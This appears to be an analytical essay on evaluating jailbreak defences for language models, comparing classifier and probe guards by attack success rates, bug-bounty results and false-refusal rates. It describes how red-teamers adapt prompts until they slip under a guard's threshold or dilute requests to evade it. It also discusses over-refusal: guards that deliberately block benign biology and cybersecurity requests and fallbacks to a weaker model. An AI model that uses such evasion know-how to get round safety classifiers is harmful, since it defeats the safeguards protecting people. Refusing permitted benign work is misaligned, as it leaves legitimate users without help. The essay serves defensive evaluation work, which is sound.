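Larger rewards and sample rubrics should make vulnerabilities easier to find, which would make the newer systems look less robust. Free queries probably have the opposite effect, because people send more of them, which lowers the rate per thousand. The size of either effect is unknown. The cleanest comparison is between the exchange classifier and the last-generation system, which were tested under the same protocol, though they protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the models matter much,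 because the classifiers provided most of the protection in the 2025 tests. When Sharma and colleagues replayed red-team queries, safety training alone cut the ASR only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

The query count depends slightly on the guard. Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for something other than red teaming. A guard that flags less would exclude more users, which would shrink the denominator and make its vulnerability rate look higher.

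They also point out that the production-grade system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. But that minimum comes from a single discovery, and a system with thirteen discoveries will usually have a shorter minimum even if both systems are equally hard to break.

Finally, the vulnerability rate describes one group of attackers working under one set of incentives, and other attackers can get different results. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

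### Stored attacks and live attackers

Stored attacks provide much more data than live red teaming. Cunningham and colleagues also compared individual guards on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all from participants whose exchanges were never used in training. Every guard protected the same model and was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so this comparison is matched much more closely than the live one.

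The guards were an activation probe, a small classifier, and an extra-small classifier about a third of its size. The probe had an ASR of about 1.4%. It beat the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one, while adding almost no compute. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier gave the lowest ASR, well below either alone. Averaging the two classifiers helped less, because their scores were more alike.

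In Karne's tests, pairs of guards that blocked a request when either one flagged it mostly failed to beat the best single guard within a shared budget. Anthropic's result doesn't contradict this, because its combination adds the scores before applying one threshold and its two parts take different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks as in the final test, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably had little effect on the result.

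The test probably favors the probe in other ways too. The stored attacks came from people who were presumably attacking systems guarded by classifiers, not probes. They would have kept changing their prompts until a classifier missed them, so the collection may be unusually hard for classifiers. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did, so matching false-refusal rates on WildChat didn't match them for working scientists.

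The scoring is also lenient for every guard, because Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the guard flags the answer at any point, even if the user has already seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues measured this problem on their chemical-weapons system by cutting each answer off where the classifier would have stopped it. Harmful content had already appeared in 117 of about 10,000 attempts, or 1.17%.

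An evaluator can quickly recalculate the ASR on stored attacks at many thresholds, but the resulting curve holds only for those attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard blocks everything scoring above 0.80, and red-teamers adjust their prompts until they get under it. They end up with 50 successful attacks, all scoring between 0.70 and 0.80, because they stopped as soon as something worked. If the evaluator replays these attacks at a threshold of 0.70, the guard stops all 50. Live attackers facing that threshold would have kept adjusting their prompts, and perhaps 30 of them would have succeeded.

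Replaying the attacks at a looser threshold misleads in the opposite direction. People who face a strict guard water down their requests to get past it, and those requests get less harmful answers even when nothing blocks them. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prototype's red-team queries against a model with no safety training and no classifiers, only about 16% succeeded, which they attribute to red-teamers having changed the meaning of the questions to get around the safeguards. An evaluator who used these queries to estimate the risk of removing the guard would get a figure that is far too low, because attackers facing no guard would ask directly.

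Measuring the true curve for adaptive attackers requires a new round of red teaming at each threshold. Testing two guards at four thresholds each would take eight campaigns, or almost 14,000 hours of work if each took as long as the 1,736-hour production-grade campaign. In practice, an evaluator gets one point per guard and can't correct a mismatch afterwards by moving the threshold, so it is more important to match the guards on the right data beforehand.

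Anthropic could have used its existing shadow deployment to match the false-refusal rates of two candidate systems before red teaming. Running both on the same month of traffic, with people checking the flagged requests, would show how often each refuses harmless users. After setting both to the same rate, Anthropic could randomly assign red-teamers to one system or the other, with the same questions, rewards and protected model. Red-teamers might still find too few vulnerabilities to tell the systems apart, but any difference would be easier to interpret.

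### Refusal rates for later Claude models

Anthropic mostly reports relative changes for its newer safeguards, rather than absolute rates. It launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a classifier that intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. When the classifier fires, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic calls this handoff a fallback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. That could mean a fall from 10% of all requests to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%. The update also rewrote the constitution to allow more benign uses, so the old and new classifiers enforce different rules.

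Fallbacks complicate a matched comparison. A harmless user who gets an answer from Opus 5 loses less than one who gets a refusal, so an operator could reasonably accept more fallbacks than refusals. An attacker also gets an answer, and whether the attack succeeded depends on what Opus 5 writes. To compare this system with one that refuses outright, an evaluator would have to judge the fallback model's answers too.

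According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026), the model's cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The summary gives no rates for any of the three. It defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic deliberately blocks some benign requests as a safety margin, and these don't appear to count under that definition. In the August post on biology, however, low-risk requests inside the safety margin do count as false positives. The same classifier could therefore have two quite different false-positive rates, depending on the definition.

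A commentary on an earlier system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that users are switched back to Opus 5% of the time. That is 100 times the production-grade system's 0.05% flag rate, but Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and the development of frontier AI models, and the 5% may be a share of conversations rather than requests. With 20 requests per conversation, 5% of conversations would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Matching a rival guard to Fable's rate requires knowing whether the 5% counts requests or conversations, and whether it includes the benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose.
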